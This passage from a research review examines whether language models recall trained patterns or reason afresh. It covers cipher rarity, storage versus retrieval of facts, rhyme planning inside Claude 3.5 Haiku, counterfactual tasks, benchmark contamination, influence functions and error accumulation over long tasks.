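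OpenAI hid o1's working from users but reported how many tokens it contained, and these counts showed the same pattern. For ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one. Its accuracy on the two versions was sometimes almost identical, because the extra computation had made up for a lack of familiar examples.

McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for what remained. A reasoning model still writes its working one token at a time, so likely text has an advantage at each step. The model may also favour lines of working that lead to a plausible answer. They couldn't check either explanation because they couldn't see the model's working.

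DeepSeek-R1's visible working fits the second explanation. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that R1 decoded a message correctly, but its working contained repeated doubts about the answer because it "does not make sense in English". R1 then failed to encode a text with a shift of 3, even though its intermediate steps were correct. These single examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was.

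Better instructions can also make up for rarity. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that writes instructions automatically and found that it helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could already carry out most of the procedure but didn't apply it reliably without being told how.

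None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Short ciphers may be too easy to show whether those models still make more errors on rare tasks than on common ones, because a model that makes almost no errors on either will show little difference.

### Facts stored but not retrieved

Rarity also matters when a chatbot answers from memory. It might get a question wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but can't retrieve it for this question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, found a way to separate these causes without looking inside the model. They tested 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

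To check whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared. In one version they asked the model to continue the passage, and in another they ended with a direct question. They turned off intermediate reasoning so that the model couldn't easily infer an answer it hadn't stored.

They tested whether the model could retrieve the fact by asking it questions without the passage. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question might be "Where did Oasis first play?", and a reverse question might be "Which famous band first played at the Boardwalk?" Each fact had two differently worded questions in each direction.

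The model answered every question eight times. Its score $g(q)$ on question $q$ was the share of gradable answers that were correct. The researchers then applied these definitions to each fact $f$:

$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

Here $E_f$ contains the two tests that use the original passage, and $Q_f$ contains the four questions that don't use it. A model could therefore have stored a fact without knowing it in this sense.

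The leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of them without working through intermediate steps. Greater size mainly helped models store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while retrieval failures made up more of the remaining errors.

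The definitions account for some of this gap. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests that include a long, helpful passage, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of the harder tests. Comparisons between groups of facts are more informative because the same definitions apply to each group.

The researchers compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without intermediate working, it could retrieve 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. For the strongest models, then, rare facts were only slightly less likely to be stored but much harder to retrieve.

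GPT-5 also retrieved fewer stored facts when a question reversed the order of the original text (74%) than when the question was direct (82.9%). However, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when models could choose from several answers. The models could recognise the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk in either direction, but were worse at producing the answer to a reversed question.

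Working through intermediate steps helped models most where their retrieval was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's retrieval of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for popular facts. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. With these steps, models built to use them recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, and at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored.

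Recalling these simple facts should need no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that the working mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, reached a similar conclusion, but also found that a model's final answer is more likely to be wrong if it invents a fact in its working. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that reasoning models don't make the best use of their working for recall unless prompted, and that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can improve this.

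Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so models have probably stored a smaller share of more obscure facts. Even so, the results help explain how summarising a supplied text differs from writing about the same subject from memory. A model summarising a text does not need to retrieve the facts from memory because the text supplies them, much as the passage in the storage test made even rare facts easy to produce.

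### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Storage and retrieval can't explain how a model writes a new couplet, in which the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. The model might write most of the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose the rhyme early and write the line to fit it.

Predicting the next token could teach a model to plan ahead. Human poets often choose the words in the middle of a line to suit the rhyme at the end. A model that anticipates the rhyme can therefore predict those words better, which lowers its loss on them. Nobody programs this planning into the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies in training, and that developers can't easily tell what those strategies are.

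Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a strategy in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute was made of 30 million features, which are units of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers could then trace which features contributed to a particular word.

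The researchers gave the model a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line.

To test whether the model used the activity at the line break, the researchers changed that activity in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end with "green", which didn't rhyme, by adding a feature for that word taken from another poem. Making the same change at other positions in the text had no effect.

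The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The model usually wrote a whole line that led to the new ending.

This is good evidence that the model can choose an ending in advance and use it to select the words that come before, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their substitute network reproduces the original imperfectly, their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Planning a rhyme also isn't novel reasoning, because the training data contain many couplets the model can learn it from.

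Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its parameters are private, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, devised a simpler test for 23 open models. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted this from the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity as it processed a new first line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers shifted its activity towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

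The method worked on all 23 models when the researchers changed the activity at the last word of the first line. This alone doesn't prove planning, because the change might only alter the sound the model uses to choose the last word of the second line. To check, the researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards that rhyme.

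Other researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The study found no sign that the model had chosen "habit" in advance. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones tested seldom planned far ahead. Researchers disagree partly over what counts as a plan, since Maar and colleagues mostly tested for a rhyming sound and Anthropic's researchers for a particular word.

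Researchers also disagree about whether models plan a rhyme at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about the rhyme there in larger open models, but that information may not affect what the models write. Maar and colleagues could strongly change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in only two kinds of model, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested smaller models with a method close to Anthropic's and found that changes at the line break never controlled the rhyme in trials covering 8,640 lines. The models may have been too small to plan, the method may have missed the plan, or the models may have chosen the rhyme only when they reached it.

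## How can recalled patterns be told apart from fresh reasoning?

Most researchers test whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out by changing the question and seeing how the score changes. They use this method because looking inside a network is slow, and few companies let outsiders do it with their best models. A few researchers instead search the training data for the documents that shaped the answer.

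| Method | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual task | The general procedure | One rule that people normally take for granted |
| New problems | The subject and the difficulty | Every problem |
| Altered problems | The structure of each problem | Names, numbers or both |
| Tracing | The question and the answer | Nothing. Researchers estimate how much each training document contributed |

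### Changing one rule

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one rule changed so that the usual answer is wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in this sense. Its clearest example is addition in base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten.

To add 46 and 37 in base nine, you start with 6 + 7, which is thirteen, or one nine and four left over. You write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 84. The steps are the ones schoolchildren learn, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who forgot that change would write 83.

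GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base ten but 38.6% of the time in base nine. To check whether it had misunderstood "base nine", the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one (in base nine, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it usually knew the rule but couldn't apply it reliably when adding.

Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks this way. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five of them, again with step-by-step prompting, and on the matching check of whether it understood the new rule.

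| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program prints | Count list positions from one, not zero | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
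| Complete a trio in the card game SET | Reverse the rule for one attribute | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

The chess score is worse than it looks, because half of the openings were legal and random guessing would have scored 50%. But on most of the tasks, the models did better than chance under the changed rule.

Familiarity explains part of the pattern within the addition task. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers often use, and did worse in base 9. Base 9 is much closer to base 10 than base 16 is, so how often people use a base mattered more here than how close it is to base 10. McCoy and colleagues found a similar effect with ciphers.

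The addition results also show that "reciting" can mean more than repeating stored answers. GPT-4 added four-digit numbers correctly 83.4% of the time in base ten and 14.6% of the time in base nine. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, far too many for people to have written out all the sums. GPT-4 must therefore have learned some procedure for adding, which this report earlier called a trained-on pattern as opposed to memorisation, but the procedure worked much better in base ten than in base nine.

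When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition in base nine rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. They stress that a gap remained, since accuracy in base ten was then 99.9%. But a model that improves this much after 16 examples was already close to being able to do the task.

The two versions of a counterfactual task may not be equally hard. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base nine are slightly longer on average. In one of the music tasks, naming the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key can take two steps instead of one, because a musician may recall the note in the usual key and then convert it. Researchers also can't be sure how rare a changed rule is in the training data. Wu and colleagues raise all these points. They also tested models from 2023, before companies began to sell reasoning models.

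### The dispute over letter strings

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy. One kind used strings of letters. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", moving the last letter one place along the alphabet.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that puzzles like this appear on web pages, so they might have been in GPT-3's training data. They wrote a variant with a shuffled alphabet, printed in the prompt, that began x, y, l, k, w, b. They also increased the step from one place to two, so that "x y l k" became "x y l b". GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3's accuracy held up on the other two types, which it could solve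 without finding a new letter in the shuffled alphabet, by deleting a repeated letter or rearranging the letters it was given.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the alphabet progressively less familiar by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75% overall. The models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and GPT-4 averaged 45%. On harder problems, such as those where the second string also ran backwards, the gap between people and models narrowed because people did badly too.

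Lewis and Mitchell also used three-by-three grids of digits with one missing entry to work out. Webb's team had always left out the bottom-right entry. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere, people's accuracy went from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference for people or GPT-4. When asked where the gap was, GPT-4 located it correctly in all nine positions.

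In the grids, moving the missing entry to an unfamiliar position hurt performance, but using unfamiliar symbols did not. This is possibly because language models learn in pretraining to predict what comes next, and an entry missing from the bottom-right corner is also the next thing to write.

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To move a letter two places, a solver has to find its position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used programs to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. It solved 40 of 60 problems with a step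 of one place and 30 of 60 with a step of two, and people also did worse with the larger step.

Hodel and West's problems were public by then, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. Webb and colleagues tested this with a new shuffled alphabet, and the results barely changed. They also examined the 50 wrong answers GPT-4 gave when it could run programs. Of these, 23 followed a rule that fitted the example but wasn't the intended one, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string. People make many errors of this sort too.

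The reply shows that a model can fail these puzzles even when it sees the analogy, but not that counting was the whole problem. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, whereas the version that used programs also wrote out its working at length, which may itself account for some of the improvement. Finding the next letter in a printed alphabet hardly takes any counting, and the models in Lewis and Mitchell's study could usually do it when that was the whole question. Counting is also a poor explanation for what happened when the gap in the grid moved.

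### New and altered mathematics problems

Much of the debate about recall concerns GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Many models scored well on it, but the problems and their answers were widely available online.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems that people wrote to match the difficulty of those in GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to drop further. The leading models of the time hardly dropped at all. Even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, which they could not have seen before, so contamination had inflated their GSM8K scores but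 did not fully account for them.

New problems may be slightly easier or harder than the old ones. *GSM-Symbolic*, also from 2024, avoids this by reusing the old problems. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with different names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and were often lower than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

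Critics, among them the statistician Desi Ivanova, replied that chance alone would produce much of this variation. If a model has probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ problems, the standard deviation of its score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 0.03, or three percentage points. A model whose ability never changed could easily score 93% on one version and 87% on the next. New numbers can also be larger than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder even for a model that memorised nothing.

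In *GSM-Symbolic*, researchers added an irrelevant remark to maths problems, and some models' scores fell by as much as 65 percentage points, a drop much too large to be chance. In a problem about counting kiwis, for instance, the remark was that five of them were smaller than average, and models subtracted the five. The models seem to have learned to do this from schoolbook problems, where nearly every number is there to be used. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence that the models had memorised the original answers.

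### Replacing familiar names

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to newer models and to texts that mention more real people and places than children's arithmetic problems do. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They also made ten versions of every article with invented people, companies, places, dates and amounts.

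An article might say when a company was founded and when it sold its first car, with a question about how many years passed in between. The invented version would have a fictional company and new dates, but the reader would still have to subtract one year from the other. The researchers wrote rules to keep each invented article coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and if an accident had 14 casualties, the dead and the injured still had to add up to the total.

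All nine models did worse on the invented articles. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all the questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its share of wrong answers rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Familiar names helped the models in some way other than letting them ignore the article and answer from memory. If the models had been answering from memory, those that read about the invented company should often have given the real company's answer. The researchers found that this happened on only 1.0% to 3.2% of the reasoning questions that models got wrong.

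The study's results suggest that part of the effect has little to do with reasoning. Some questions only required the model to find a statement in the article, and accuracy also fell for every model on the ones whose answers changed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell by 7.8 points on these questions and 8.0 points on reasoning questions. Invented names may be harder to keep track of in a long text. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on finding statements and 7.8 points on reasoning, so this can't fully explain the drop for every model.

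The models' accuracy fell as the researchers replaced more of the real names and numbers in an article with invented ones, reached its lowest point when about half had been replaced, and then partly recovered. An article that mixes real and invented details contradicts what a model has learned about the things it still recognises, while a wholly invented article contradicts much less.

More reasoning didn't close the gap between scores on the real and invented articles. Of the two versions of OLMo-3-7B tested, an open model, the one that writes out a chain of thought scored 15.0 points higher on the real articles and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones. Its gap was therefore slightly wider. Telling GPT-OSS-20B to reason for longer didn't close its gap either.

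### Questions that begin "what if"

Unlike base-nine arithmetic, many questions about changed circumstances have no right answer, such as what the world would be like if people had never taken to smartphones. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions about science, history and society into a test called WhatIfBench.

GPT-5.4 graded the answers in two ways. It broke each answer into a chain of causes and effects and checked what share of the links the answer supported. It also marked the answer against a list of points a good explanation should cover. The final score is the average of the two grades. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.1.

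We can learn little about recall from these scores. Wang and colleagues did not pair each question with a real-world version or report human scores on the same questions, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the changed premise. A score of 64.6 also doesn't mean that 64.6% of the answer was true, because the grader's first measure was whether the text supported its own links. The questions came from public websites, including forums where people have written alternative histories for years, so a model can draw on many essays of this type.

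The errors are more useful. Among answers that scored below 60, the share that drifted from the premise ranged from 14.5% for GPT-5.5 to 38.8% for Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Drifting can mean slipping back into assumptions about the real world, a mistake one would expect from a model that leans on familiar text. But for every model, a more common fault was a missing or unsupported link between cause and effect, which someone who had read nothing about the subject could also produce.

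### What a lower score proves

Doing worse on the altered version does not prove that a model was only reciting. A model that could only recite would get almost nothing right once the usual answer became wrong. Claude 1.3, one of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, did behave like this. Without step-by-step prompting, it got 99.8% of its sums right in base ten and 0.2% in base nine.

GPT-4 can't have scored 38.6% by luck, because the sum of two two-digit numbers in base nine has more than a hundred possible values. Reciting sums in base ten wouldn't have produced that score either. Part of its ability to add carried over to unfamiliar conditions, though part depended on familiar ones. Wu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, describing reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum. They found that models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the changed ones.

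People also do worse on unfamiliar versions. They solved fewer letter puzzles when the step grew from one place to two, and fewer of the harder puzzles when symbols replaced letters. Wu and colleagues suspect that people given enough time would cope with most changed rules, but they tested no people. Hodel and West did test people, and they warn against reading too much into the comparison. Children do worse than adults on many reasoning tests, and nobody concludes that children can't reason about anything new. Testing people is still useful because it shows whether the altered version is harder in itself. When people's scores stay level and a model's fall sharply, as with the moved gap in the grid, greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the model's drop.

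Wrong answers are often more informative than the size of the drop in score. In 2024, three models gave the traditional seven-crossing answer to the altered river riddle, which was strong evidence of recall. In MemoReason, models almost never gave the original answer, so a similar drop in score must have had another cause.

A steady score doesn't prove that a model reasons either. Its developers may have trained it on the variants, as Williams and Huckle feared they would with altered riddles. A test that changes only the numbers can rule out memorisation, but the model may still be following a pattern from its training. Changing a rule is a better test of whether the model can adapt its method, though even adding in base nine takes only a small adjustment to a very well-known procedure, not a new one.

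### Tracing answers to the training data

If a model solves a problem it has never seen, something in its training must have prepared it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues used a technique called influence functions to look for that preparation.

The idea is to ask how much more or less likely an answer would be if one particular document had counted for slightly more in training. Nobody could retrain a large model once for every document, so the technique estimates the result from the finished model:

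$$I(z, q) \approx \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a document and $q$ is a question with its answer. $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. Each gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in that parameter. The influence is positive if the changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is too large to calculate exactly, so researchers use an approximation.

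Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and five million documents from their pretraining data. They asked the models factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Then they ranked the documents by their influence on each answer.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were largely different for each question. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to be influential for many questions of the same type, and they often showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code.

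The difference makes sense because a page that gives the height of one mountain doesn't help with the height of another, while a page that explains how to calculate a slope helps with every pair of points. For example, the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) is (8 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3. A model that learns the method from such pages doesn't need to have seen this particular answer.

Five million documents are a small sample of what these models were trained on, so the answers to the mathematical questions may have been in documents that the researchers didn't check. But the answers to factual questions did appear in the same sample, which makes the contrast hard to dismiss. The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show what later training adds. Ruis and colleagues give good evidence that models can learn a general procedure from examples of it. But finding a slope is a standard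 school exercise, and their questions did not require the models to devise a procedure that the documents lacked.

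## Why do familiar steps fail in long or new combinations?

A model that has learned to find a slope may still fail at a problem that takes fifty such calculations, or at one where the slope is a single step in an argument that no document contains. The two failures are easy to confuse because in both cases the model can do each step by itself. In the long problem it only has to avoid making a mistake, while in the unfamiliar argument it has to work out which steps to take.

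Length and unfamiliarity are separate sources of difficulty. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes many steps, but the method is familiar. The riddle of the farmer with the larger boat takes only three crossings, but the usual solution doesn't fit it. Many tests make a puzzle harder by making it bigger, which tends to increase both length and unfamiliarity, because bigger versions take more steps and are rarer in the training data.

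### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the answer. If the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting everything right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a task of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a task of 100 steps about 37% of the time. A task of 1,000 steps almost never succeeds.

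Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula round to find the length $H$ at which a model's success rate falls to $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of getting 69 steps in a row right. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance over about 693 steps. The improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

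By contrast, if each word in a 100-word poem has a 1% chance of being weak, the poem will have one weak word on average, and most readers will hardly notice.

Real models don't make independent errors, and Sinha and colleagues found that this can lower their accuracy further on long tasks. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task didn't require the model to work out a method or recall any facts. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake.

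Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that this comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, since a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

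Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family didn't have this problem. That may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, or because these models no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns and so start fresh each turn. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Checking also breaks the assumption of independence, but in the model's favour. Suppose a correct result goes wrong at the next step with probability $\varepsilon$, and a wrong result gets corrected with probability $c$. If $s_n$ is the chance that the result is right after $n$ steps, then

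$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability $c$ at each step. Over a long task, the probability $s_n$ that the model is on track after $n$ steps settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. If the model never corrects its errors, $c$ is zero and $s_n$ falls towards zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.09$, $s_n$ settles at 90%, and adding more steps doesn't lower it further.

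Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proved a similar result and drew a pessimistic conclusion. They assumed that $c$ is tiny, on the grounds that a model that continues from a wrong result will reach the right one only by luck. That assumption is reasonable if the model never checks its earlier steps, but much less so if it rereads its working and fixes mistakes.

Software can do the checking too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. The system treated every move as a separate task, asked for several answers and accepted one only when it led the others by enough votes. It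 also threw out answers that showed signs of trouble, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting works because separate attempts seldom make the same random error. If three independent attempts are each right 99% of the time, at least two of them are right 99.97% of the time, and 100 such steps in a row are all right about 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model misunderstands the rule, because every attempt will then tend to make the same mistake. The Tower of Hanoi also has a well-known solution that divides easily into single moves. The result shows that a language model can complete a long task, but the researchers had already decided how to divide the work.

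### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Dziri and colleagues wanted to know whether models learn a general method for combining steps or only match pieces of problems they have seen. They represented a calculation as a graph, in which every number is a point and arrows lead from it to the numbers calculated from it. For 7 × 49, the graph includes these steps:

1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
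2. 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34.
3. Put 34 in front of 3 to get 343.

The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of steps. Its width is roughly how many numbers the solver must track at once. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider, though a child can still do each step.

GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Even when trained on worked solutions, it failed completely on problems that needed a longer chain of steps, or more steps in parallel, than its training examples.

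To look for matching, the researchers checked whether the training examples contained the whole calculation leading up to each number in a graph. Calculations from problems the model got right appeared in the training examples much more often than calculations from problems it got wrong. The model also learned shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication.

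In one test of four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. An error partway through a multiplication should usually make the result wrong, so the model must often have reached its answer some other way.

This is good evidence that these models relied heavily on fragments, though a correlation can't prove that the fragments caused the correct answers. The tests also don't separate the effects of length and novelty, because the larger multiplications had more steps and were of a size missing from the training examples. Length seems to have played a part, because earlier errors carried into later steps. Deep in the graph, models more often did a correct step on a wrong number than made a new mistake.

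GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models, and the training here consisted of imitating examples, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning on checkable answers can do. But they do support using the early chatbots as Dziri and colleagues recommended in 2023, for tasks that need only a few steps or allow some leniency in judging the result. Most poems and polite letters allow a lot of leniency.

### Why writing out the steps helps

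A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer 347 × 86 immediately, it must produce the first digit of 29,842 before it has written any of the multiplication. With a chain of thought, it can write that 347 × 6 is 2,082, that 347 × 80 is 27,760, and that these add up to 29,842. It can break each of these steps down further if necessary.

Writing out the steps turns one hard prediction into many familiar ones. The training data are unlikely to contain this exact product, but they contain huge numbers of small sums and single-digit multiplications. The model can also read intermediate results such as 2,082 from the page instead of keeping them in its internal activity. More steps mean more chances for error, but ten steps that are each 99% reliable are far better than one guess that is usually wrong.

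Sinha and colleagues measured the benefit by giving models many words in one turn, asking for the total, and finding the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the ordinary models tested managed more than six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. With a long chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right to do this.

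Long sums are easier than tasks in which each answer is needed to find the next, because the model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups. *Think Fast* (2026) found that even the best recent models could reliably complete only five or six of these dependent steps without writing out a chain of thought.

However, a chain of thought can't supply a method by itself. Schoolbooks explain how to break a multiplication into steps, but someone facing an unfamiliar puzzle has to find useful steps themselves, which may be the hardest part.

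### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple questioned how far reasoning models had overcome these problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made gradually larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg | $2^n - 1$ |
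| Checkers jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces on a line with one gap | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks world | Rearrange $n$ blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary version of the same model. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their length limits.

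Length only partly explains these failures. The reasoning version of Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

A constant error rate doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results either. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A 2% chance of error per move would put the first mistake at about that point, but it would also make the model fail the five-disk puzzle nearly half the time. So the model's moves must have been less reliable in the larger puzzle from early on.

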